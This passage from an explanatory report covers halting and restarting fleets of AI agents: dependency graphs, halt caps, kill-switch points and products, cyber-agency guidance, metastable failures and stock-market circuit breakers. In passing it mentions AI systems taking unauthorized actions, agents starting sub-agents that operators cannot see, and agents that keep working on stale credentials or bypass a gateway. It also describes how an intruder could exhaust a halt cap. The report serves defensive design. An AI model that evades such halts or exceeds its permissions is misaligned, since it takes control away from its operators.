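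The firm could apply the same division to its agents. An agent would halt immediately on evidence about itself, such as a run of failed actions. An alarm from a shared signal would go to a central controller that could count how many other agents had received it. This would solve the problem that one agent cannot tell whether others are halting too, but a controller failure would also affect the whole fleet.

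### Halting only the agents that depend on the fault

When an agent fails, a firm can also halt just the agents that use its output. If an agent that reads supplier invoices fails, the agents that make payments based on its output should stop, but an agent that configures servers can continue. To apply this rule, the firm needs a *dependency graph*, a map with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output.

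Narayanan and Nagaraj tested a rule that blocks an agent if any agent it depends on, directly or through others, has failed. Their simulated bank had 17 agents with 15 dependencies between them. When they made the trade-execution agent fail, the rule blocked the six agents that depended on it, and the other ten kept running.

The ratio of six to ten is weak evidence about real fleets. The researchers prove that the rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so the ratio depends entirely on the graph they drew. In the same graph, a failure of the credit-decision agent would block four agents, and a failure of the capital-reporting agent would block three. The study used synthetic data and no running AI agents. It confirms that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't show whether blocking downstream agents prevents harm.

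Two of the six blocked agents monitor position limits and raise an alert when a trade breaches one. Their input may be unreliable once the trading agent fails, but people investigating the failure would still want their alerts. The firm could let monitoring agents continue with a warning on their output while it blocks those that move money.

The rule also blocks an agent when only one of its sources has failed. The alerting agent still had one working source, but the arrows do not show whether it needs both sources or could have continued with just one.

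The graph must be complete to limit the damage correctly. AI agents can choose tools and delegate work while they run, which creates dependencies that nobody declared. If the graph omits one, an agent may keep acting on bad data. Loops are also a problem because every agent in a loop depends on all the others, so one failure would block them all. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by treating each pass as a separate set of agents and limiting the number of passes.

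This rule offers no protection if every agent depends on the same source. In the firm's graph, all 1,000 agents depend on the anomaly score, so the rule halts them all if the firm treats a broken feed as a failed source. Dependency-based halts therefore work best in a fleet that the firm has already divided into cells.

### Capping the number of simultaneous halts

A cap limits how many units an automatic system can remove at once. Envoy, a widely used program that distributes requests among servers, normally sends them only to servers that pass their health checks. According to Envoy's *Panic threshold*, if fewer than 50% of the servers are available, Envoy by default ignores the checks and sends traffic to all servers, including those that fail, to prevent a cascade of failures.

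The website in the earlier example has ten groups of servers that each carry 80 units of load and can handle 100. If six groups fail their checks, then without the cap the other four would have to carry 200 units each and would fail too. With the cap, all ten groups receive 80 units each. If the checks were wrong, every visitor gets an answer. If they were right, about 60% of requests fail and the four healthy groups serve the rest.

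Operators can also configure Envoy to send no traffic to any server once availability falls below the threshold. Envoy's documentation recommends considering this for services that tend to fail completely, because it reduces their load sooner. It is a poor choice for a service that can still answer some requests. If there is a backup group of servers, Envoy uses it first. With half of the main group healthy and a fully healthy backup, Envoy sends 30% of the traffic to the backup and continues to follow the health checks.

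A rule that ignores health checks only when every server has failed them can take effect too late. Twilio's *How to use Health Checks to improve AWS Load Balancer Resiliency* warns that in such a setup, if one network address still passes, it may receive all the traffic. AWS now lets customers set a minimum number of healthy servers, so that its load balancer starts using all servers, including those marked unhealthy, before the last healthy one fails.

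A cap can also override checks that are working correctly. In *All cluster endpoints are active despite health checks*, Lazovskiy (2023) asked why Envoy kept sending connections to database servers that had failed their checks. His setup had one main database, and the standby copies were supposed to fail so that they would receive no traffic. Another user, Stephan Zuercher, replied that so many failed checks had probably triggered the panic threshold, and advised setting it to zero. With one main server and two standbys, for example, only a third of the servers would ever pass, so normal operation would trigger the threshold.

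The firm could allow at most 100 of its 1,000 agents to halt automatically within an hour, but it would then have to decide what happens when the 101st agent's breaker trips. Letting that agent carry on is risky if it moves money. A safer rule is to block its new actions and call a person, so that the cap limits full halts without switching off protection.

An attacker who can trip many detectors can exploit the cap. Suppose an intruder feeds strange orders to 100 stock agents and uses up the hour's quota of halts. If agents beyond the cap keep running, the intruder can then steal money through the invoice agents while their alarms have no effect. The firm can make this harder by setting a separate cap for each job and exempting halts based on an agent's own behaviour from the cap. It should also alert staff whenever the fleet reaches a cap. Removing the cap would let the same intruder shut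 down the entire firm by tripping every detector.

### Telling a bad feed from a real emergency

A real emergency can also trip every agent at once, for example if an intruder reaches the whole fleet or a corrupted update changes all the agents. From inside the fleet, this looks the same as a feed stuck at 1, so counting alarms does not distinguish the two.

Suppose nine out of ten mass trips come from a bad feed. The probability of a real emergency is then 10%. By the rule for comparing the costs of the two errors, a full halt pays only if

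0.1 × C_miss > 0.9 × C_false,

which means that a missed emergency must cost more than nine times as much as a needless halt.

An independent check can considerably change the probability that a mass trip reflects a real emergency. Suppose the check reports an emergency in 95% of real emergencies and in 5% of cases where only the feed is bad. Out of 1,000 mass trips, 100 are real emergencies, and the check confirms 95 of them. The other 900 come from a bad feed, and the check wrongly confirms 45. A confirmation therefore raises the probability of a real emergency from 10% to 95/140, or 68%. The check reports no emergency in the remaining 860 cases, of which five are real, so that result lowers the probability to 0.6%.

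| What the firm knows | Probability of a real emergency | A halt pays if a missed emergency costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| All the agents tripped | 10% | 9 needless halts |
| They tripped and the check confirms it | 68% | about half a needless halt |
| They tripped and the check contradicts it | 0.6% | 171 needless halts |

The right response differs between payments and servers because a needless halt costs much more for the servers. In the earlier figures, a needless halt costs $100 per invoice agent and a missed fault costs $9,900. For all 400 invoice agents, a needless halt therefore costs $40,000 and a missed fault $3.96 million. A needless halt of the whole fleet cost $1 million, mostly because server agents stopped halfway through their changes. Suppose the server agents account for $900,000 of that, and a missed emergency among them would cost $3 million.

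| | Invoice agents | Server agents |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if the probability exceeds | 1% | 23% |
| After a mass trip (10%) | Halt | Finish current changes and start no others |
| If the check confirms (68%) | Stay halted | Halt |
| If the check contradicts (0.6%) | Restart | Return to normal |

The invoice agents should therefore halt first and wait for the check. Even a slow check, such as the bank's record the next morning, is useful here because no money leaves in the meantime.

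The server agents need a faster check because they keep working until it reports. If the $3 million of harm built up evenly over three hours, waiting ten minutes would cost about $167,000 in a real emergency, or an average of $17,000 per mass trip. Halting the agents immediately would waste an average of $810,000 per mass trip. Waiting is much cheaper on these figures, but it would be the wrong choice if a single bad change could destroy the firm's data. Letting an agent finish its current change is also unsafe if an intruder controls that agent.

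The result depends heavily on the check being independent. If the check read the same broken data as the feed in three out of ten cases where the feed was bad, a confirmation would raise the probability of a real emergency to only 24%, barely enough to justify halting the server agents. Cells can provide some of the missing evidence, because a single fault is less likely to cause alarms from ten separate feeds, unless the feeds share software.

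The firm will also have trouble estimating how often mass trips are real, since it may have seen only two or three. Even if the estimate is far off, halting payments is still the right decision as long as more than 1% of mass trips are real. The decision to restart them is more sensitive to the estimate. If more than about 16% of mass trips were real, a single all-clear from the check would leave the risk above 1%, and the invoice agents should stay halted until the firm had more evidence.

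## Stopping and restarting work that spans several domains

Halting the invoice agents may not stop all the work they started. A software agent depends on several machines, some owned by other companies, and a payment it sent a second ago may already be at the bank. Restarting is also risky, because 1,000 agents that resume work at once can overload the systems they use and trip their breakers again.

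### Where a halt can take effect

An agent built on a language model works in a loop. Its *process*, the running program, sends a task description to the servers that run the model. The model returns the next action, such as paying an invoice. The process then calls a tool to carry it out, often through a *gateway*, a checkpoint that can inspect and refuse calls. The call travels over a network and carries *credentials*, the keys or passwords that give the agent access. The firm can break this loop at five points.

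| Where the halt acts | What stops | What can continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process | The agent's own program | Commands already sent, scheduled jobs, and other agents it started | Whoever runs the machine |
| The tool gateway | Calls that pass through the gateway | The agent's planning, and calls that take another route | The firm or its gateway supplier |
| The credentials | New logins, and calls to services that check access every time | Sessions already open, and work that needs no credentials | Whoever issues the credentials |
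| The network | Contact with other machines | Work on the agent's own machine, and instructions that others have already received | The firm's network staff or its cloud provider |
| The model's servers | New decisions by the model | Scripts already running, and agents that can switch to another model | The model provider, or the firm if it hosts the model |

Stopping an agent's process can leave a lot of other work running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026, warns that agents can start further agents that operators may not see. Many companies also run software that restarts crashed programs, so a halt has to block the restart too. Stopping the process also erases whatever the agent held only in memory, including which step of a task it had reached.

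A halt at the gateway is more selective. The firm could refuse new payments but still let an agent check whether an old one went through. It should limit these checks to known addresses, because just opening a web address can confirm a request or start a password reset (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*).

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it only if the services that accept them check whether they are still valid. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only once, at startup. When an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent keeps using the saved approvals to reach sensitive accounts. Revoking the agent's permissions would fail to halt it for the same reason, because the system would not check them again. The agencies recommend checking every request at a central decision point and issuing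 credentials that expire when the job is done.

Short-lived credentials make a halt faster, but they also make the fleet more dependent on the service that issues them. If the firm refuses to renew one-hour credentials, an agent keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average, compared with two and a half minutes for five-minute credentials. But if the issuing service breaks down for ten minutes, every agent with five-minute credentials loses access, compared with about a sixth of those with one-hour credentials. A central decision point creates a similar dependence. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes another option from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a proxy that adds the credentials to each request without showing them to the agent. The firm can then cut off access at the proxy immediately.

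The effect of a network halt depends on what the agent could reach beforehand. Heaton sets out the NCSC's four levels of restriction. An agent at level 1 can reach the whole internet, and one at level 2 can reach only approved addresses. At level 3 it can reach only the service that runs its model, so cutting that connection also stops new decisions. At level 4 the agent has no outside access and the model runs beside it, so the firm would have to stop the process or switch off the machine. The strictest level therefore prevents the most harm in normal operation but leaves fewer ways to halt the agent.

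A model provider can stop decisions for every customer at once, which is far more than one firm usually needs. But an opinion piece in Gulf News notes that a provider's control over its service does not extend to copies that others run independently.

### What the cyber agencies recommend

On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions, the NCSC published interim advice that organizations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner, the NCSC says this may take more than stopping the process, and calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect agents from their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises keeping the agents, their supporting systems and the model's servers separate where possible. Separation makes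 it easier to halt one part without stopping the others.

The joint guidance from May recommends that agents stop by default and refer the problem to a person when they are uncertain. This is sound advice for a single agent, but if a shared feed goes silent, 1,000 agents could stop and ask for help in the same minute. The guidance also recommends that agents keep some functions running when others fail. The two recommendations can conflict, so the firm has to decide which one applies to each kind of work.

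The agencies also recommend that the operator keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are actually running. The operator can only halt agents it knows about. If the registry lists 1,000 agents but 1,040 are running, a halt that works through the list will miss 40. To prevent this, the agencies recommend denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry.

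The agencies advise using such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the firm has already given its 400 agents too much authority, because they pay invoices without approval.

Neither document prescribes a single order for using the five points, and the right order depends on the fault. If an agent is malfunctioning but not compromised, it is good to start at the gateway, because this preserves the process and its records for investigators. If an intruder controls the agent, the firm should cut the network first, since the agent may be able to bypass the gateway.

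### Products that stop agents

Security companies have begun to sell these halts as products. CrowdStrike introduced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says an authorized administrator can use it to terminate an agent, block it from restarting on one or more chosen machines, and cut its access to the company network. The product logs every use.

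CrowdStrike advertises that the switch terminates an agent "where it runs", but at launch it acted at the gateway, and termination on the machine itself was due "soon". In September, SiliconANGLE reported that the company's AI gateway was still in an early test version. Around the same time, a CrowdStrike representative told SiliconANGLE that the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect.

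Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Mitiga sells detection, so he has a commercial reason to stress this difficulty, but his point is sound. Suppose one of a firm's 400 invoice agents starts paying the wrong accounts, and all 400 share one login. The bank's records show the bad payments but not which agent made them, so the firm has to halt all 400. If each needless halt costs $100, halting the other 399 costs the firm $39,900.

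Separate identities solve that part of the problem. The NCSC and the joint guidance recommend one for each agent, and CrowdStrike sells a product that assigns them and limits each agent's access to the length of its task. The NCSC also encourages firms to make their agents' traffic easy for outsiders to trace back to the firm, so that a bank or supplier that notices trouble knows whom to call. Identities help less with a common-cause failure, such as all 400 agents misreading the same file. The firm then doesn't need to find out which agent is at fault, but it still has to find out whether the alarm is real.

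Other products differ mainly in what they cut off. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes one from Straiker that can suspend an agent, withdraw its access to particular tools and data, or take it offline. JetStream Security's product disables individual agents without affecting the rest. Trust3 AI's can trip automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. If the agents' scores share data, several agents could halt together.

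### Work that is already under way

None of these halts can recall a payment that an agent has already sent. Gulf News notes that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. Similarly, halting an agent that edits customer records does not correct the records it has already changed.

A halt can also stop an agent after it has acted but before it has recorded the action. Suppose an invoice agent sends a payment, waits three seconds for the bank's reply and then marks the invoice as paid. At 20 invoices an hour, the agent spends one minute of every hour waiting. If the firm kills all 400 agents at a random moment, about seven of them will have sent a payment without recording it. After a restart, agents that rely on the firm's records will pay those invoices again.

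The standard protection is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank can refuse a number it has already processed. The agent has to save this number before it sends the payment, because if it creates a new number after the restart, the bank will treat the repeated payment as a new one.

Tasks with several steps need a plan for stopping partway. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem (1987) described one for databases in *Sagas*. The designer divides a long task into steps and gives each step a *compensating transaction*, an action that reverses its effect. If the task cannot continue, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps, starting with the latest. A stock order might look like this:

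| Step | Compensating transaction |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve $5,000 in the budget | Release the $5,000 |
| 2. Place the order with the supplier | Cancel the order |
| 3. Book a delivery | Cancel the delivery |
| 4. Ask the warehouse to clear space | Tell the warehouse to use the space again |

If a halt comes after step 3, the firm can either finish step 4 or undo steps 3, 2 and 1. It would undo the latest step first because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the firm released the budget first, another agent could spend the $5,000 while the order still stood.

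A compensating transaction does not fully restore the earlier state. The supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and a refund leaves two entries in the accounts where there were none. Some steps, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, cannot be compensated for. Designers therefore try to put irreversible steps last, after every check that could stop the task. The joint guidance suggests rating agents' actions by how reversible they are and requiring a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences.

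Whether the firm should finish or undo the interrupted work depends on what caused the halt. If the anomaly feed broke, the stock order is probably sound and the firm should finish it. If the supplier file was corrupt, the firm should undo the order, using its own log of completed steps rather than that file.

Either choice needs access to systems that the halt may have blocked. An agent with no credentials cannot cancel an order it placed. The firm therefore needs a separate recovery program whose credentials let it cancel orders and check payments, but not create new orders or payments. The joint guidance also recommends a way to return agents to an earlier version that behaved well. This repairs the agent, but the firm still has to correct what the faulty version did.

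### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Machine builders face a similar choice between stopping immediately and stopping in good order. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

| Stop category | What happens in a machine | Nearest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut power to the moving parts at once | Kill the process and revoke its credentials |
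| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the controls cut the power once it has stopped | Finish or undo the current task, then revoke the credentials |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Pause the agent but leave its access in place |

Cutting the power immediately can be slower and more dangerous than a controlled stop. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for a long time without power, when its motor could have braked it in seconds. But a controlled stop works only if the controls work. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment. Category 2 does not qualify because a fault could set the machine moving again.

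An agent can be left to finish its task before stopping if the fault lies elsewhere, such as in a broken feed. If the agent itself is faulty or an intruder controls it, letting it finish gives it more time to do harm. Machine builders face a similar risk when a motor has to brake itself, and they often limit it with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the machine is still moving. The firm could do the same for its 300 server agents. If half of them are in the middle of a change when the halt comes, and 95% of changes end within ten minutes, a ten-minute timer would interrupt at most seven or eight.

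### A safe state for each domain

No single stop category is right for every kind of work, because the least harmful condition differs.

| Work in progress | Safe state | What an immediate stop can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A payment | Unsent payments stay unsent, and someone checks the sent ones with the bank | A payment with no record, which the firm may make twice |
| A stock order | No new orders, and existing orders stand until someone reviews them | An order without a delivery, or a delivery without an order |
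| A server change | The change is complete, or the old settings are back | A machine with half of its new settings |
| A self-driving car on the road | Parked out of traffic | A stationary car in a live lane |
| A drone in flight | On the ground in a clear place | A falling drone |

Whether a state is safe can also depend on how many agents enter it at once. Many drones fly back to their starting point when they lose their radio link, which is sensible for one drone. Suppose 50 drones lose the same link and return to one landing pad. If the pad can take one drone a minute and their batteries will last 20 more minutes, 30 of them will have to land somewhere else.

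A halt at the firm shows how the domains interact. At 14:00, staff learn that the invoice and stock agents have been using a corrupt supplier file that arrived an hour earlier. The server agents have not used the file, but some of them are replacing the machines that hold the payment records staff now need. The firm has to halt all three groups in different ways.

| Time | Invoice agents | Stock agents | Server agents |
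|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The gateway refuses new payments | The gateway refuses new orders | Each agent finishes its current change and starts no others |
| 14:10 | Staff begin checking the last hour's payments with the bank | The recovery program cancels wrong orders that suppliers have not shipped | A timer stops any remaining changes, and staff repair those machines |
| 15:00 | Staff try to recall wrong payments and pay urgent invoices by hand | Staff decide whether to keep or return goods already shipped | The agents stay paused until the payment checks are complete |

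The invoice agents handled about 8,000 invoices in the hour before the halt. If 1% of those payments relied on corrupt entries, staff have 80 payments to recover. Staff can find those payments only if the machines that store the payment records are working. If the firm had killed the server agents at 14:00, it might have left those machines half configured and delayed recovery in the other two domains.

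The stock agents, in turn, depend on the invoice agents. When a supplier accepts a cancellation, it may owe the firm a refund, which the invoice agents would normally match to the order. While the invoice agents are halted, someone else has to do this. A firm that plans a safe state for each domain separately can easily miss such links.

### Restarting in stages

A restart is safe only if the cause of the halt is gone and the unfinished work is in order. Gulf News advises staff to check incomplete transactions, correct the records and find out which scheduled jobs are still active before restarting. Similarly, IEC 60204-1 says that resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine, only allow an operator to start it with a separate command.

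Agents also need to repeat any checks they made before the halt. Suppose an agent confirms that an invoice is unpaid, but the firm pauses the agent before it sends the payment. During the halt, an employee pays the invoice by hand. If the agent resumes where it stopped, it will pay the invoice again. It should restart the task, or at least recheck the invoice.

A low anomaly score is weak evidence that a restart is safe, because halted agents do nothing unusual. The score may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.2 only because the firm has stopped paying invoices. The firm needs to check that the original fault is fixed, for example by comparing the repaired supplier file with the supplier's own records.

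Even where the score is informative, the firm should not restart agents at the same level that halted them. If agents halt above 0.9 and restart below 0.9, a score that fluctuates between 0.88 and 0.92 stops and starts them repeatedly, and every cycle leaves more work half finished. Engineers avoid this with *hysteresis*, which means using separate levels for trip and reset, as a home thermostat does when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The firm might trip at 0.9 and allow a restart only after the score has stayed below 0.7 for half an hour. A wider gap prevents more cycling but keeps healthy agents idle for longer.

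Trial requests, like those of a half-open breaker, can then show whether the repair worked, but a small batch can miss a remaining fault. If the fault still spoils 5% of invoices, 20 test invoices have a 36% chance of showing no errors, while 100 have a 0.6% chance. The tests should use small invoices that a person checks before any money leaves. They don't show whether the bank's systems and the firm's database can handle the load when all the agents return.

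Restarting is harder than normal operation because a backlog builds up during the halt. The firm receives 8,000 invoices an hour, so a three-hour halt leaves 24,000 waiting. If the 400 agents work through the queue as fast as they can, they will exceed the limit of 25 invoices an hour each and halt again. If the firm limits each agent to 24 an hour, together they can process 9,600 an hour, enough for the 8,000 new invoices and 1,600 from the backlog. Clearing the backlog then takes 15 hours.

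Returning the agents in stages solves this only if the queue gives each agent a fixed amount of work and lets the rest wait. Otherwise, the first 100 agents would share all the incoming work, which is 80 new invoices an hour each, even before they touch the backlog. They would trip almost immediately. With that limit in place, the firm could add 100 agents every half hour, pausing if errors rise, and process the most urgent invoices first.

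Agents that restart at the same moment can also overload the services they call. Spreading 1,000 restarts randomly over ten minutes keeps the average below two a second. Restarting by hand can have a similar effect. When data-centre staff in Virginia reconnected sites manually, the load returned gradually, though it took hours. The NCSC's advice to run new agents during office hours first is also useful for restarts, because more people are available to notice a second failure.

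### When overload outlives its cause

Sometimes a system stays down after the original fault is gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues (2021) called this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A trigger, such as a brief network fault, pushes the system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has ended. Bronson and colleagues argue that engineers should treat the loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it.

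Retries commonly create a loop. Suppose the firm's payment database can answer 300 calls a second, and the 1,000 agents together send it 200. A network fault interrupts the calls for ten seconds. When the connection returns, the agents send their new calls and repeat the ones that failed. The database falls behind and starts answering calls that the agents have already given up on. Nearly all its work is then wasted, so the new calls also fail and the agents repeat them.

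Let λ be the number of new calls a second, r the number of times an agent repeats a failed call and C the database's capacity. If almost every call is failing, the total load is λ(1 + r). The database can recover without help only if

λ(1 + r) < C, which is the same as λ < C/(1 + r).

| Retry rule | Load during the failure, with 200 new calls a second | New calls a second must fall below |
|---|---|---|
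| No retries | 200 | 300 |
| One retry per call | 400 | 150 |
| Three retries per call | 800 | 75 |
| Retries limited to 10% of new calls | 220 | 273 |

With one retry per call, the system runs normally at 200 calls a second until something disturbs it, but then it cannot recover at that load. Bronson and colleagues call a system in this state *vulnerable*. The state is hard to notice because a vulnerable system can run for months without errors. Real databases usually complete some calls even when overloaded, so their exact limits differ, but they too can carry more load than they can recover from.

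A circuit breaker can end such a failure by stopping calls long enough for the database to catch up, provided the agents' trial calls do not all arrive together. A simpler protection is to limit the agents' retries to 10% of new calls. As the last row of the table shows, the load then never exceeds the database's capacity, and the database recovers as soon as the network does.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Lexiang Huang and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and finds that retries sustained more than half of them. It also attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failures. The study relied largely on public incident reports, which companies tend to write only after serious outages, so these figures do not show how common metastable failures are.

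### The AWS outage of October 2025

During an AWS outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure continued after its cause had ended, and health checks removed working capacity. According to Amazon's summary, the outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time in its northern Virginia region.

It began in the software that keeps the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of one program update this list. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, another copy installed a much newer list. The slow copy then replaced that list with its older one, which the other copy deleted as out of date, leaving DynamoDB with no addresses. As with the paused invoice agent, the slow copy had acted on a check that was no longer valid.

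Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and DynamoDB was working normally about 15 minutes later. But EC2, the service through which customers rent virtual machines, still could not start new ones. Its management software keeps a temporary lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks that need DynamoDB. Many leases had run out during the database failure. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

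Amazon calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the description of a metastable failure. The database had recovered, but the overload continued because the failed renewals kept producing new work. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected parts of the management software, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 a.m. the leases were back. Virtual machines that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout.

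The recovery then caused a new failure. EC2 began to start new machines, but another system had a backlog of network settings to deliver, so some machines went into service before their connections worked. Health checks by AWS's Network Load Balancer alternately failed and passed on these machines, so the load balancer repeatedly removed capacity and put it back. This extra work slowed the health-check system, and the delayed results led it to take load-balancer capacity in whole zones out of service, including some healthy capacity. Customers saw connection errors where the remaining capacity could not carry their traffic.

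At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones, which restored the healthy capacity. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered. They had also limited how many new machines customers could start, and relaxed those limits gradually from 11:23 a.m. until launches returned to normal at 1:50 p.m.

Amazon said it would cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and make EC2's systems accept work based on queue length. It also switched off the address-updating software worldwide until it had fixed the fault. Halting that software was safe because DynamoDB can keep using its existing addresses for a while without updates.

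The firm may have to suspend some automatic halts while its agents restart, as Amazon's engineers did. Its detectors were trained on ordinary days, so they could mistake a 24,000-invoice backlog for a fault. But suspending the halts leaves the firm exposed if the original fault comes back. A compromise is to keep the breakers that respond to an agent's own errors, and have the ones that respond to volume alert a person instead of halting the agent.

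## What stock-market halts show about known thresholds

Unlike solar inverters and load balancers, stock traders may change their behavior as a threshold gets closer, because exchanges publish their thresholds and anyone can see how close the market is to one. A trader who expects a halt can sell first, and if enough traders do so, their selling can cause the halt. US exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988, so there is a long record of how people and trading programs behave when they know the rule that will stop them.

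### The American rules

The United States halts its whole stock market when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, at most once a day | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

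*Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes the halts that apply to individual stocks. Each stock has a band of permitted prices around its recent price. If the stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the industry regulator FINRA, explains how a market-wide halt works. A central data system compares the index with the three thresholds every second. When the index crosses one, the system alerts the exchanges, which halt more than 9,000 securities.

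The system receives the index through three feeds, but one company calculates the index for all three, so an error in its calculation could halt every stock at once. The working group recommended that a separate organization also calculate the index. It also considered using the price of a single traded product, such as a futures contract, as the signal. Its members from trading firms strongly preferred an index, and one of their criteria was whether a brief shortage of buyers in one product could cause a false halt.

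The halt reaches some related markets later than others. CME, where S&P 500 futures trade, does not receive the automatic message. During the four market-wide halts of March 2020, its staff learned of each one on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

### Three decades of changing thresholds

The first thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. In 1988 the lower threshold, 250 points, was a fall of 12%. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the threshold to 350 points in January 1997, when that was a fall of about 5.4%, but by October it was only 4.5%.

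On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later noted that the market had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. They found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

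The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high for the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon the Dow dropped about 9% in minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Some shares traded for as little as one cent, but the stock market stayed open because the Dow's fall never reached 10%.

A much smaller halt did take place at about 2:45 p.m., when an automatic rule at CME paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds because it had rapidly lost 5%. Stock prices began to recover at around the same time. The timing suggests that a halt can be useful even if it is too short for people to take in any news, though it does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. Because the rule responded to a sudden fall, traders probably had little time to sell before the pause.

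In 2012 the SEC approved the current thresholds, which lie between the two earlier sets.

### The magnet effect

A threshold can make a fall worse if traders sell early for fear of being unable to sell during the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect* because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled investors who have to trade for reasons of their own, such as a need for cash. When a halt looks likely, they trade earlier than they otherwise would, when fewer others are ready to take the opposite side, so their orders move the price further.

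Suppose the index is down 5% and some pension funds plan to sell shares in two equal batches, at 2 p.m. and 3 p.m., each of which will push the index down by one percentage point. If the funds keep to their plan, the index is down 6% after the first batch, and new buyers may arrive before the second. If the funds fear a halt and sell everything at 2 p.m., the index is down 7% and the market halts. The funds sell the same number of shares in both cases, so the halt is caused only by the timing of the sales.

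Subrahmanyam also considered a rule that halts a large market and a smaller one together. As a halt approaches, some traders move to the smaller market, so prices vary less in the large market and more in the smaller one. A regulator who watched only the large market could conclude that the rule had calmed traders when it had moved some of the price variation to the smaller market.

### A model without panic

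Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. In their model, a single stock pays out at the end of the day, and all investors see a continuous stream of news about the payout. The investors are either optimists, who start with 90% of the wealth and have accurate beliefs, or pessimists, who expect the payout to grow by two percentage points less over the day. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock. If the price falls 5% below its opening level, trading stops for the rest of the day.

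An investor who has borrowed to buy stock could be ruined if bad news arrives while trading is halted. Investors in the model will not accept any risk of ruin, so none of them will be in debt during a halt. The optimists can then hold only as much stock as they can buy with their own money, and the pessimists have to hold the rest. The price must fall until the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into the stock.

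Let S_A be the price if all investors were optimists, S_B the price if all were pessimists, and ω_A and ω_B each group's share of the wealth. Without a halt, the price is a weighted average of the two:

S = 1 / (ω_A/S_A + ω_B/S_B).

The price at the moment of a halt is the lower of S_A and S_B. A quarter of the way through the day, S_B is about 98.5 if S_A is 100. If the optimists hold 80% of the wealth by then, the price would be 99.7 without a halt, but with one the pessimists would set it at 98.5.

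The optimists foresee this drop, so they start to sell as the price nears the threshold, which makes the price more sensitive to news. A quarter of the way through the day, volatility at the threshold is 6% a day, almost twice what it would be without the rule. Three-quarters of the way through, it falls to 4.5%, because a halt would then lock investors in for less time.

Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next few minutes. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trip. The rule does have a benefit in the model, because days with a high-to-low price range above 6.5% become rarer, though days with a range between 4.5% and 6.5% become more common.

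These results depend on the fear of ruin. In another version, the payout could fall only so far, so the optimists could safely keep some debt during a halt. The rule still lowered the price and raised volatility when the optimists started with 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they started with 90%, as in the main version, it raised the price and lowered volatility.

The model also describes a market that works well without a circuit breaker, so a halt can improve little. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, circuit breakers do better in models where some traders know more than others. In those models, a pause can give information time to spread.

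### China's four-day rule

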